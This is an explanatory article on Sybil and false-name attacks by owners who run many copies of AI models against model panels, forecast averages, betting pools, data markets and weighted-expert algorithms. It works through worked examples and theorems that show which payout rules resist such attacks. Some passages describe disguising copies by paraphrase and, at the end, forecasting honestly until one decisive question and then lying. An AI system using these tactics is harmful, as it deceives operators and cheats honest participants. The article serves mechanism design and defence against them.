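# Sybil attacks by copied AI systems on aggregation and wagering schemes

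## Copies, split identities and what they attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as several to gain influence or payment that a system distributes among its participants. The name comes from research on computer networks, and economists and computer scientists have studied nearly the same tactic in auctions. Sybil attacks also threaten schemes that combine the work of several AI systems, such as panels of models that vote on an answer, forecasts that average many models' probabilities, betting pools for forecasters, and markets that pay suppliers of data or models for what they contribute.

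Suppose ten models, each from a different firm, vote on whether a statement is true. One firm registers nine more copies of its own model. It now holds 10 of the 19 votes, so its model decides every question, although the copies add no new information. Averaging gives little protection. If nine models put the probability of an event at 0.3 and the tenth puts it at 0.9, the mean is 0.36; with nine more copies of the tenth model, it rises to 0.62. The median, which statisticians often prefer because one outlier has little effect on it, jumps from 0.3 to 0.9.

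An *owner* is the person, firm or system that controls one or more accounts and collects their combined gains. In this example, the owner is the firm. An *account* is an identity as it appears in the scheme. The panel's operator sees 19 accounts and cannot tell from the list that ten of them have the same owner. An owner may have honest reasons to hold several accounts (two departments of a company might each enter a forecast), so holding several does not by itself show an attack.

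An owner's gain from extra accounts depends on what the scheme distributes. In a vote or an average, the owner gains weight, as above. In a contest or a wager, the owner gains prizes or winnings. If the organiser draws a winner by lot from ten entrants, nine more entries raise one owner's chance from one in ten to ten in nineteen. Betting pools are harder to exploit because each account has to put up a stake, and an owner with 100 coins has 100 coins under any number of names. Any gain has to come from how the payout rule combines stakes with forecasts. A scheme may also pay credit to each participant. An operator who divides 100 coins equally among ten contributors pays each of them 10, but if one contributor adds nine copies, that owner collects about 53 and every other contributor about 5.

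### Replication and pure splits

An owner can fill its extra accounts by copying or by dividing. *Replication* means entering the same model, forecast or data under more than one account. A *pure split* divides one stake, dataset or system among accounts without duplicating any of it. Burnat and Davidson (2026) make this distinction for training-data markets in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. In their model, a provider replaces one identity with several whose datasets add up to the original. The split is pure if the datasets do not overlap, and it is a replication split if the same item appears under more than one name.

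The distinction matters because replication and splitting leave different traces. Replication puts the same or nearly the same items in different accounts, and an operator can look for them with digital fingerprints of files, measures of similarity between texts or images, or software that detects paraphrase. A pure split creates no such duplicates. If a provider owns photographs of two rare bird species and sells those of each species from a separate account, comparing the pictures will not connect the accounts. The operator then needs evidence about the accounts themselves: links between them, patterns of behaviour, licence records, or the checks that banks carry out on a customer's legal identity.

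A bettor can split its money and copy its forecast at the same time, for example by dividing a stake of 100 coins between two accounts and entering the same forecast from each. The matching forecasts are weak evidence that one bettor controls both accounts, since honest bettors often agree.

### Where the ideas come from

The term "Sybil attack" dates from 2002, when Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* described the problem for peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central server. Such systems guard against faulty or hostile members by giving the same task to several remote computers, or by dividing a secret among them. This protection fails if two of those computers are really one. Douceur therefore distinguished the *entity*, the party that communicates, from the *identity*, the lasting label it communicates under. Owner and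 account correspond to that pair. He credited Brian Zill with suggesting the name; *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* gives "pseudospoofing" as an earlier term. If each faulty entity can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction of about φ/g of faulty entities. Douceur's main conclusion was that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks remain possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

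Research on auctions had reached the problem a few years earlier. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara published conference papers on it in 1999 and 2000, and extended them in a journal article whose 2002 preprint is titled *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. A *false-name bid* is a bid under a fictitious name, for instance from a second e-mail address. A combinatorial auction sells several goods at once and lets bidders bid on bundles. A standard design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, charges each bidder the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose one bidder values either of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12, because the rival loses that much value. If it instead bids 7 for each good under two names, the mechanism treats each name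 as a separate bidder. If one of the names were absent, the rival would win and the others' surplus would be 12. With both names present, the others' surplus is the 7 that the other name gains. Each name therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5, and the bidder gets both goods for 10.

Yokoo and colleagues went on to prove that no combinatorial auction can both withstand false-name bids and always give the goods to those who value them most. They also found a condition under which the standard mechanism is safe: the surplus that newcomers add must never grow with the number of bidders already present. The example breaks that condition. When the rival is the only other bidder, a bid of 7 for one good adds nothing to the total surplus, but once the other bid of 7 is in, it adds 2. The false names are profitable because the two bids add more surplus together than they would separately. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara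 (2000), in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, designed an auction that removes the incentive to use false names but does not guarantee the best allocation.

### Two standards of robustness

Two definitions of a safe scheme are easy to confuse. A wagering scheme is *sybilproof* if its payouts do not change when accounts with identical reports merge, split or move stakes among themselves. A scheme is *false-name-proof* if no owner can raise its total payoff by using extra accounts. Two toy schemes show that neither property implies the other.

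In a small betting pool, three bettors each stake 2 coins and forecast an event. The pot of 6 coins goes to the forecast closest to the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Accounts that tie share the pot in proportion to their stakes. This pool is sybilproof because a bettor who splits 2 coins between two accounts with the same forecast collects exactly what one account would have. Suppose two of the bettors report 0.3 and 0.7, and the third thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. With one account, the third bettor's best option is an extreme forecast, which wins the pot half the time and returns 3 coins on average. With two accounts, the third bettor can stake one coin on a forecast of 1 and one coin on a forecast of 0, and collect all 6 coins whatever happens. The pool is sybilproof but still vulnerable to false names, because sybilproofness covers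 only accounts that report the same forecast.

A scheme can be false-name-proof without being sybilproof. One example is a scheme in which the operator returns each account's stake minus a fee of one coin. It is false-name-proof because an owner who opens extra accounts only pays more fees. It is not sybilproof because two accounts with identical reports would receive one coin more in total if they merged.

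Under Burnat and Davidson's test for false-name-proofness, the total paid to all of an owner's accounts after the attack must not exceed what the owner is paid when honest. They call a division of payments *false-name-neutral* when the owner's accounts together keep exactly the share that its single account had. They also measure the *manipulation gain*, which is the owner's total payment after the attack divided by its payment when honest, so 1 means no gain and 2 means that the attack doubled its income.

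The meaning of a false-name-proofness claim depends on which manipulations it covers. Burnat and Davidson define the property against a stated class of manipulations. The auction definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires that a truthful bid under a single name be the best choice whatever the others do, but it assumes that nobody can impersonate another real bidder. A mechanism that resists collusion can still be vulnerable to false names. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, an auctioneer sets a price for a single item, draws the buyer at random from everyone who bids above it, and charges that price. No group of bidders gains by misstating their values together, but a single bidder improves its chances with every name it adds.

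### What is particular to AI systems

Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, who reported a claim that only time and energy limit how many online personas someone can invent. A person who runs ten accounts by hand soon runs short of both. The owner of a language model can write one program and start as many copies as their computing budget allows. For a simple vote, they can run the model just once and post its answer from ten accounts. The copies can also act at the same time, so the scheme's operator can't rely on the limits of one person's working day to hold back an attack.

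A single owner can run many AI agents (models that plan and act in repeated steps with software tools). In a post of 17 September 2026 on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That many agents would outnumber a panel of a thousand independent accounts by thirty to one. These agents did research and engineering for a single known owner, and a monitor screened their actions, so the figure is evidence of scale but not of attacks.

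Owners can also disguise their copies. Burnat and Davidson list ways of altering data before resubmitting it, such as paraphrasing it, translating it into another language and back, and generating synthetic examples from it. Language models make all of this easy. In a panel of agents, an owner can give each copy different instructions, so that the wording of the answers varies while the errors that come from shared training remain. Similar answers don't prove that agents have a common owner, however, because two unrelated firms may rent the same model, and their agents will then tend to answer alike.

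How well an operator can see copies and split identities depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts deployments by the rules that participants share. At one end, a single organisation governs every agent, so it can know who owns each one, and if a panel contains ten copies, the organisation chose to put them there. At the other end, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In between, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, which can include rules on registration. Reid and colleagues expect agents to deal increasingly with unknown counterparties from other organisations, and they list replicating populations of agents among the failures to guard against.

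### Measuring what a participant adds

Schemes that pay for contributions need a way to measure them, and several measures are in common use. Here v(S) is the value that a group S of participants produces together, such as the accuracy a model gains from training on their data. A participant's *marginal contribution* to a group is how much v rises when they join. It depends on who is already in the group, and the measures differ in which groups they include.

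Burnat and Davidson use a game with two providers, A and B, whose datasets are worth 0 alone and 1 together. For example, one dataset could contain English sentences and the other their French translations.

- The *leave-one-out value* is the loss in total value when one participant is removed and all others stay. Without A the total falls from 1 to 0, so A's value is 1. B's is also 1, and the two add up to twice what there is to share.
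- The *Shapley value* averages a participant's marginal contribution over all orders in which participants could join. If A comes first it adds 0, and if it comes second it adds 1, so A's value is 1/2, and so is B's.
- The *Banzhaf value* averages the marginal contribution over all subsets of the other participants, each equally likely. A can join the empty group, where it adds 0, or B, where it adds 1, which again gives 1/2.

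If the two datasets were interchangeable, with each worth 1 alone and the pair also worth 1, both leave-one-out values would be 0, because removing one dataset would not reduce the total value. The Shapley and Banzhaf values would still be 1/2.

Shapley and Banzhaf values are both *semivalues*, weighted averages of a participant's marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of the group the participant joins. They always agree for two participants but can differ for three. With three, the Shapley value gives weight 1/3 to joining the empty group, 1/6 to joining each of the other two participants alone, and 1/3 to joining both, while the Banzhaf value gives each of these four cases 1/4. Shapley values always add up to the total value, so an operator can pay them out directly. Banzhaf values may not, so Burnat and Davidson rescale them to the total before treating them as payments.

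That rescaling can weaken robustness to splitting. Suppose A divides its dataset between two accounts, so that value arises only when both of them and B are present. A's two accounts and B's account then each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and A's total stays at 1/2. If A uses three accounts instead, its total drops to 3/8, so neither split benefits A. But if the Banzhaf values are rescaled to sum to the full value of 1, splitting into two accounts gives each account 1/3 and raises A's total to 2/3, the same as under the Shapley value.

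## Betting pools that divide the stakes by forecast accuracy

An organiser who wants probability forecasts but has no budget for them can have the forecasters pay one another. Most such schemes start from a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report their true beliefs. The best-known example is the Brier score, 1 − (x − p)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is proper because a forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p lowers their expected score by (p − q)².

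Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a *competitive scoring rule* in 2004. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) restates it as paying each account its own score minus the average score of the other accounts. The payments add up to zero, so the organiser pays nothing, and each account still does best by reporting honestly because it cannot change the others' scores. But nobody puts up a stake, and every account carries the same liability, so an owner who opens another account enlarges its bet.

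Suppose that n players start with one account each, and that one owner's score exceeds the average of its n − 1 rivals by d (if it scored worse, d is negative). With one account, the owner receives d. If it enters the same forecast from k accounts, each of them competes with n + k − 2 others: k − 1 copies, which have the same score, and the n − 1 rivals. The copies add nothing to the gap, so each account receives only d(n − 1)/(n + k − 2). The owner collects that amount k times, and its net payoff becomes

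d × k(n − 1)/(n + k − 2).

If there are four players and the owner has three accounts, the multiplier is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. It applies to both gains and losses, and approaches n − 1 as the owner adds accounts.

Suppose Ann forecasts 0.9, Bob 0.6, and Cara and Dan 0.5 each. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.99, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.75, and Ann receives 0.21. With three accounts she receives 0.378. If the event does not happen, her loss grows from 0.52 with one account to 0.94 with three. Ann still wants the extra accounts because she believes the event is 90% likely, so she expects to gain 0.246 on average with three accounts and only 0.137 with one. Every player who disagrees with at least one other has the same incentive, since under a proper score each of them expects to beat the average. An overconfident forecaster therefore has as much reason to multiply its accounts as an accurate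 one. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, note that competitive scoring rules encourage pseudonyms for this reason.

### Weighting each score by the stake behind it

In their 2008 paper, Lambert and colleagues ask each player to put a stake into a common pot, and they divide the pot by a rule that they call the *weighted-score mechanism*:

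payout to account i = mᵢ × (1 + sᵢ − s̄).

Here mᵢ is the account's stake, sᵢ is its score from 0 to 1 under a proper scoring rule, and s̄ is the average score of all accounts, weighted by stake. An account that scores above the average gets back more than it put in. No account can win or lose more than its stake.

The 2014 paper derives the rule from horse-race betting. In a *parimutuel* pool, the bettors who backed the winner share the pot in proportion to their stakes, so a bettor's best choice depends on how much money the others have put on each horse. Lambert and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying every net payoff by the fraction of the money that backed the winner. Each bettor then does best to back the likelier outcome. The paper then replaces "right or wrong" with the Brier score so that bettors can state probabilities.

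Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each stake 10 coins on forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.99, 0.84 and 0.75, and the average is 0.86. Ann scored 0.13 above the average, so she wins 10 × 0.13 = 1.3 coins, while Bob loses 0.2 and Cara loses 1.1. Each player's gain or loss is the sum of separate bets against the other two. In each bet, the player with the larger squared error pays the other the difference between the two squared errors, multiplied by both stakes and divided by the pot. Ann collects 0.5 from Bob and 0.8 from Cara, and Cara also pays Bob 0.3.

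If Ann divides her 10 coins between accounts with 4 and 6 coins and enters 0.9 from both, they win 0.52 and 0.78, the same total of 1.3. Sybilproofness requires that the total payout to any set of accounts with the same forecast stay the same however they divide their combined stake, whatever the outcome. The formal definition also requires the payout to each account outside the set to stay the same.

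In the weighted-score mechanism, accounts with the same forecast have the same score s, so they affect the average s̄ only through s and their combined stake. Dividing that stake differently among them changes neither, so s̄ and each outsider's payout stay the same. The accounts' total payout, which is their combined stake times (1 + s − s̄), also stays the same.

Adding stakes to the competitive scoring rule would not be enough to make it sybilproof. When all stakes are equal, the weighted-score mechanism pays the same as the competitive rule times (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of accounts, and Lambert and colleagues point out that sybilproofness depends on this factor. Suppose two players stake one coin each, and their scores differ by d. Under the competitive rule, with payoffs scaled to the stakes, the better player wins d. If both players split their coins evenly between two accounts,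 each account is scored partly against its owner's other account, and the better player wins only 2d/3. With the factor included, the better player wins d/2 in both cases.

An owner can still gain by betting more. If Ann adds a second account with a fresh stake of 10, she has 20 of the 40 coins in the pot and wins 1.95, the same as she would have won from one account with a stake of 20. Researchers have since built learning rules on this payout formula, using a forecaster's weight in place of its stake.

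The operator can still undo this protection by publishing the plain average over accounts. Ann can then divide her 10 coins among eight accounts and move that average from 0.67 to 0.83 without changing her winnings. An average weighted by stakes would stay at 0.67.

### How few rules have these properties

The 2014 paper proves that the Brier pool is essentially the only scheme with a certain set of properties. The theorem covers schemes that divide the whole pot among the players, never give anyone a negative share, and have payouts that vary smoothly with the forecasts (they must be twice continuously differentiable). Lambert and colleagues then require the following:

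- The scheme is anonymous, so exchanging two players' names only exchanges their payouts.
- A player's expected share rises as its own forecast moves closer to the true probability.
- A player's expected share falls as another player's forecast moves closer to the true probability.
- The scheme is sybilproof.
- The shares do not change if all players multiply their stakes by the same factor.

Only one family of rules meets every requirement on the list. Its net payoffs are those of the Brier pool multiplied by a constant κ (kappa) between 0 and 1, which sets how much of each stake is at risk. With κ = 1/2, Ann would win 0.65 instead of 1.3, and every player would be sure to keep at least half of its stake. With κ = 0, the operator would return the stakes. Lambert and colleagues recommend κ = 1, which puts the most money at risk. If the designer drops the last requirement, κ may vary with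 the size of the pot, but nothing else changes.

The proof relies heavily on sybilproofness to extend the result from equal stakes to unequal ones. When all stakes are equal, the other requirements already force the scheme to compare squared errors. Sybilproofness then requires that a player with three coins receive exactly what three players with one coin each and the same forecast would receive combined. This fixes the payouts for all stakes that are whole multiples of some coin, and the proof covers every other stake by making the coin smaller and smaller.

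The squared errors come from the requirement that a forecast closer to the truth always earns more in expectation. The 2008 paper requires only that honest reporting be best and that the scheme be *normal*, meaning that if a player raises its own expected payoff by changing its report, nobody else's expected payoff rises. Together with anonymity, sybilproofness and a balanced budget, these conditions again give the weighted-score formula, but the score can be any smooth, strictly proper one (meaning that only the honest report gives the best expected score).

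A designer who wants a different scheme has to give up one of the properties. Lambert and colleagues describe a variant in which half of the players supply the range of plausible answers that sets the scoring rule for the other half. The scheme averages over all such divisions. It rewards accuracy more sharply when most forecasts are close together, but it is no longer sybilproof, because an owner with two accounts can use one to help set the scoring rule for the other.

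### Accounts with different forecasts

Sybilproofness does not cover accounts with different forecasts, and an owner could exploit this gap in the closest-forecast pool described earlier. A contest that pays only for rank has a similar weakness. The weighted-score mechanism does not have this weakness because, according to the 2008 paper, a group of players maximises its total expected payout only when each of them reports truthfully. An owner with several accounts should therefore report the same belief from each, and the number of accounts then makes no difference.

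With the Brier score, this argument holds even if the owner has no firm belief. Suppose the owner's accounts hold m of the W coins in the pot and make different forecasts. The owner would earn more, whether or not the event happens, by staking the same total from a single account on the stake-weighted average of those forecasts. The difference is m × (1 − m/W) times the variance of the forecasts. If Ann stakes 5 coins on a forecast of 1 and 5 coins on a forecast of 0.8, she ends up 0.067 coins worse off either way than if she had staked 10 coins on 0.9. The Brier pool is therefore false-name-proof as well as sybilproof, even for an owner who dislikes risk.

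The same arithmetic gives separate owners a reason to collude. Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that players with different beliefs can raise their joint payoff under every outcome by all entering one suitable forecast, as Chen, Devanur and colleagues describe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*. If Ann and Bob both report 0.75 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, they gain 0.15 coins between them at Cara's expense, whatever the outcome. Proving that Ann and Bob are different people would not prevent this. The operator also loses information, because the average of their forecasts stays the same but the forecasts no longer show that they disagree.

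### Risk, learning and limits on stakes

The claim that honest forecasts are best assumes players care only about their expected winnings, which Lambert and colleagues consider reasonable when stakes are small. A player who dislikes risk can make its winnings more certain by moving its forecast towards the others' average. The operator then gets a less honest forecast, but the player still gains nothing from a second account.

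The theory also assumes that players do not change their beliefs in response to what others do. Lambert and colleagues study players who start from the same prior beliefs, receive private information, and take into account what the others' bets reveal. Such a player reports a forecast that differs from its belief if it can learn something about the outcome from the size of the pot. In one example with three players, a player who believes the probability is 50% reports 42/85, or about 49%.

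This bias depends on the player's fraction of the pot, so it becomes negligible when many players bet and none contributes a large share of the pot. The operator should not rely on the number of accounts to judge this. If one owner supplies half the money in a pool of 100 accounts, that owner's fraction is one half, and the operator cannot assume the bias is negligible.

The paper sets a minimum and a maximum stake to make this analysis tractable. A maximum for each account brings the original problem back in a milder form, because a well-informed owner who wants to bet 30 coins under a limit of 10 can open three accounts. The competitive scoring rule is the extreme case, in which every account has the same liability. An operator who accepts any stake can calculate the payouts without knowing which accounts belong together, but limiting how much each owner can bet requires that knowledge.

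Players also need a reason to enter. In a pool without a subsidy, one player's gain is another's loss, and people who only want to make money may stay away if they suspect the others know more. The 2014 paper describes two ways for the operator to add money. It can add a fixed sum to the pot and divide the total by the usual shares, which remains sybilproof because the shares follow the stakes. Or it can enter its own forecast and stake like any other player. Forecasters then take money from the operator on average only if they are more accurate than it is. An owner who fills its accounts with copies of the operator's forecast gains nothing from this subsidy.

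If an operator instead pays each account its Brier score in coins and requires no stake, an account that always answers 0.5 earns 0.75 coins per question. An owner with 100 such accounts earns 75 coins per question without contributing any information. Lambert and colleagues warn that schemes with no risk of loss reward uninformed and even misinformed forecasters, encourage extra accounts, and are impractical for large groups that anyone can join.

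### Removing the riskless profit

Chen and colleagues show that whenever the other players in a weighted-score pool disagree, a newcomer can make a risk-free profit with only one account. With the Brier score, the newcomer can do this by forecasting the stake-weighted average of the others' forecasts. A newcomer who stakes 10 coins against Ann, Bob and Cara and reports 0.667 wins 0.217 coins whether or not the event happens. Any forecast between about 0.626 and 0.688 is also safe.

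Players submit their bets at the same time, so nobody knows the right forecast in advance. Chen and colleagues give the example of an advertising exchange in which companies bet through machine-learning systems within milliseconds. An owner in such a pool might estimate its rivals' forecasts by running similar models, and could then collect money for a forecast that adds nothing to the average.

Their alternative is a family of *no-arbitrage* mechanisms, which pass this profit to the operator. In the simplest version, each player bets against the stake-weighted average of the other players' forecasts. If the event happens, Ann wins 1.28 coins, Bob loses 0.47, Cara loses 1.25, and the operator keeps 0.43. The operator keeps the same amount if the event does not happen.

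Chen and colleagues define sybilproofness differently from Lambert and colleagues. They let an owner enter different forecasts from its accounts and require only that doing so cannot raise its expected payoff. They prove that a large class of their mechanisms meets this standard, including those that treat the two outcomes symmetrically, never lose money for the operator, and compare each player with a suitable kind of average of the others. In the proof, they first replace all the rivals with a single opponent who holds their combined stake. They then show that the average of the owner's forecasts has an expected score at least as good as that of the separate forecasts.

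In the simplest version, splitting costs the owner money. If Ann divides her stake into 4 and 6 coins, her accounts win 1.13 coins in total instead of 1.28, because each account bets partly against the other. She also does 0.16 coins worse if the event does not happen. So the scheme is false-name-proof but not sybilproof in the strict sense, because the payouts change when accounts merge or split. Two honest players with the same forecast would do better to merge.

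### Pools that put more money at risk

In the Brier example, only 1.3 of the 30 coins change hands. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, show that earlier truthful pools often leave players with money that they would still willingly bet with one another. A pool is *Pareto optimal* if no further bet could benefit one player without harming another. Freeman et al. prove that no truthful pool can be Pareto optimal if it also ensures that the operator never loses money and that no player expects to lose by taking part.

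The parimutuel consensus mechanism, which Eisenberg and Gale defined in 1959, is not truthful. It uses two contracts. A "yes" contract pays one coin if the event happens, and a "no" contract pays one coin if it does not. The operator looks for a price π for "yes" and 1 − π for "no" at which equal numbers of both contracts sell. Accounts with forecasts above π spend their whole stake on "yes", and accounts with forecasts below π spend theirs on "no". Accounts whose forecast equals π buy as many contracts as are needed to make the numbers equal.

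For Ann, Bob and Cara, the price is 0.6. Ann spends 10 coins on "yes", Cara spends 10 on "no", and Bob spends 5 on "yes". The table compares their gains and losses in coins with those in the Brier pool.

| Player and forecast | Brier pool, event happens | Brier pool, event does not happen | Consensus mechanism, event happens | Consensus mechanism, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 0.9 | +1.30 | −3.37 | +6.67 | −10.00 |
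| Bob, 0.6 | −0.20 | +1.13 | +3.33 | −5.00 |
| Cara, 0.5 | −1.10 | +2.23 | −10.00 | +15.00 |

In *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, Freeman and Pennock prove that this mechanism is sybilproof, Pareto optimal, anonymous and budget balanced, and that no honest player expects to lose. It is also *envy-free*, meaning no player would rather have another's contracts at a price it could afford. Under a mild condition that rules out extreme patterns of forecasts and stakes, it is the only mechanism with all six properties.

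A player can still gain from a false forecast, because its forecast can move the price. In Freeman and Pennock's example, three players with one coin each believe an event's probability is 0.4, 2/3 and 0.8, respectively. If all three report truthfully, the price is 2/3, so the middle player expects no profit. If that player instead reports 0.6, the price falls to 0.6 and it expects to gain 1/18 of a coin. Freeman and Pennock prove that such opportunities vanish as the number of players grows.

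Freeman and Pennock also tested how common these opportunities are, using forecasts from an online contest on 1,643 American football games. The contest had no stakes, so they generated them at random. When they drew the stakes from a very unequal distribution, only 55 of the 82,150 players they checked could gain from a false forecast, and those players held on average 119 times the mean stake. With equal stakes, they found no such player. In pools of ten players, however, about 10% could gain. They assumed that the manipulator knew everyone else's forecast, so manipulation would be harder in practice. But they tested one account at a time, and an owner who spreads a large stake over many accounts still has the market power of the whole stake.

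The mechanism is sybilproof but not false-name-proof, because an owner can gain by making different forecasts from different accounts. Suppose an owner has one coin and a fixed belief of 0.5. The other players hold four coins, and the owner thinks it equally likely that three are on a forecast of 0.9 and one on 0.1, or the reverse. An honest forecast earns 0.25 coins on average, and the best false forecast from a single account earns 0.259. Using two accounts, with half a coin on 0.625 and half a coin on 0.375, the owner earns 0.267, a small gain. One account can hold back some of the owner's spending, and so get a better price, in only one of the two cases, while two accounts can do this in both.

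Freeman and colleagues' double clinching auction keeps honest reporting as a best choice and comes close to Pareto optimality. It sells "yes" and "no" contracts in two auctions with rising prices, and a bidder secures contracts when the other bidders can no longer afford the whole supply. In simulations with real contest data, it came much closer to Pareto optimality than earlier truthful pools.

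The auction is not sybilproof, because its rules allow trade only if at least four accounts have placed stakes. If Ann, Bob and Cara each use one account, no trade takes place. But if Ann splits her stake into two accounts of 4 and 6 coins and reports 0.9 from both, the fourth account allows trading to begin. Her accounts then buy "yes" contracts, which she values at 0.9 each, at prices that start at 0.6. She now expects a profit, whereas with one account she expected none, so the auction is not false-name-proof either. An operator who uses it in a small pool needs to know whether the fourth account belongs to a fourth player.

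### Kelly bettors and free starting balances

In the pools above, players choose their stakes before the betting starts. In a market, a player can also choose how much of its wealth to risk. A *Kelly bettor* maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, which makes it more cautious as it gets poorer. Freeman and Pennock mention that such a bettor does best by dividing its money between the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. With 10 coins and a belief of 0.9, it puts 9 coins on "yes" and 1 on "no". Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock studied markets of such bettors in a 2012 paper.

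The price in such a market follows from simple accounting. Let bettor i have wealth wᵢ and belief pᵢ, and let W be the total wealth. The bettors spend w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … on "yes" and the rest of W on "no". The market must sell equal numbers of both contracts, so the price of "yes" has to equal the fraction of all money that the bettors spend on it:

π = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)/W.

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. If Ann, Bob and Cara each have 10 coins, the price is 0.667. When the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/π, so Ann's 10 coins become 13.5. If she instead splits her 10 coins between accounts of 4 and 6, they become 5.4 and 8.1, again 13.5 in total. The price is the same either way, because only Ann's total wealth enters the formula.

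This argument assumes that a new account brings no new money, but many play-money markets give every newcomer a starting balance. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each received their 10 coins this way, and Ann opens seven more accounts. She now has 80 of the 100 coins in the market, and the price rises from 0.667 to 0.83, although nobody has learned anything. If the event happens, she gains 6.7 coins instead of 3.5.

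Free balances also weaken the link between a bettor's wealth and forecasting record. In a market of Kelly bettors, those who forecast badly lose money and with it their influence on the price. If Ann has one account and the event does not happen, her 10 coins shrink to 3, but she has 10 again if she can abandon that account and open another.

If players can exchange their winnings for real money, the owner can profit without any forecasting skill. Suppose the operator gives each account 10 free coins and lets players withdraw only what they win beyond that balance. When the price is 0.5, an owner can open two accounts and bet one balance on "yes" and the other on "no". One account ends with 20 coins and the other with none, so the owner withdraws a profit of 10 coins whatever the outcome, without risking its own money.

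The operator can avoid these problems by putting its subsidy into the market as its own bet, because that sum does not grow with the number of accounts. But this does not help forecasters who have nothing to stake. To give them starting balances safely, the operator has to limit each owner to one balance, which requires knowing which accounts have the same owner.

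## Forecasts that weight each model by its record

Forecasters with nothing to stake can still earn influence through their record. An operator who combines several models' forecasts can trust them all equally at first and then shift weight towards the accurate ones. The usual method is the *exponential-weights algorithm*, or Hedge, which the survey *Online Learning* (2018) traces to a 1997 paper by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. It runs as follows:

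1. Each of the N accounts starts with a weight of 1/N, unless the operator has reason to trust some more than others.
2. In each round, every account submits a forecast. The operator uses the weighted average, or draws one account at random according to the weights and follows it.
3. After the event, each account incurs a loss between 0 and 1. For probability forecasts, a natural loss is the squared error.
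4. The operator multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The learning rate η (eta) sets how quickly the weights respond.

If two accounts forecast 0.9 and 0.4 and the event happens, their losses are 0.01 and 0.36. With η = 0.1, their weights move from 50% each to 50.9% and 49.1%. A single round changes the weights little, but the changes compound. An account whose losses total L has a weight, before rescaling, of its starting weight times exp(−ηL).

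### The head start that copies get

An owner who enters k copies against a single rival starts with k times the rival's weight. The copies together outweigh the rival until each copy's total loss exceeds the rival's by ln(k)/η. For 100 copies and η = 0.1, that gap is about 46 units, where one unit is the largest possible loss in a round. The gap grows with the logarithm of k, so each further copy adds less to it. With 10,000 copies, it is about 92 units, only twice as large.

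If the copies always forecast 0.5, they lose 0.25 per round. A rival that loses 0.15 per round needs about 460 rounds to catch up. In the long run, an operator that follows one account at random each round loses about 46 units more than if it had followed the rival from the start. If the owner had entered only one account, the difference would have been about 7 units.

The operator's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the account that turns out best. *MetaCURL* (2024) restates the standard guarantee that, with a suitable η, the regret after T rounds is at most √((T/2) ln N), whatever the forecasts and outcomes. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 107 with 10 accounts and 186 with 1,000. So if one owner adds 990 copies to a panel of ten, the bound rises from about 0.011 to 0.019 per round. The guarantee still limits the damage from the copies because the best original account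 remains on the panel, and the operator's total loss cannot exceed that account's by more than the bound.

The guarantee depends on choosing η to suit the number of rounds, T. With a fixed η, the bound is ln(N)/η + Tη/8, and the second term grows linearly with T. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) gives a version that lowers η over time, so the operator need not know T in advance. An attacker may not need copies if the operator uses the classical algorithm. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) studied a panel with one honest and one malicious expert. The classical algorithm could not resist the malicious expert, but an adaptive version was asymptotically optimal for the operator.

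Operators who average probability forecasts and score them by squared error get a much stronger guarantee and can keep η fixed at 1/2. A general result in Mourtada and Maillard (2017), *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, limits the regret to ln(N)/η for losses of this kind. With η at 1/2, the bound is 4.6 units for 10 accounts and 13.8 for 1,000, however many rounds there are. The larger η also reduces the head start of 100 copies from 46 units to 9.

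### When the head start matters

Many forecasting exercises are too short for the weights to offset the copies' advantage in numbers. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) tested learning rules on forecasts of American football games, with 267 games in a season. If 100 copies take part and η is 0.1, a single rival's average loss per game must be 0.17 lower than theirs for it to match their combined weight by the end of the season. Copies that always forecast 0.5 lose 0.25 per game, so the rival's average loss would have to be below 0.08. With η = 1/2, an average loss of about 0.215 would be enough, but the copies would still outweigh the rival for nearly the whole season.

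The head start fades only if the copies forecast worse than their rivals. If one owner has 100 accounts, nine rivals have one each, and all the models are equally accurate, the owner keeps about 92% of the weight indefinitely. This does not raise the operator's regret as long as the copies keep forecasting well. But the owner can forecast honestly on routine questions and then lie on the one that matters. Even the largest possible loss on that question reduces the copies' weight, before rescaling, by only 10% if η is 0.1, or by 39% if η is 1/2.

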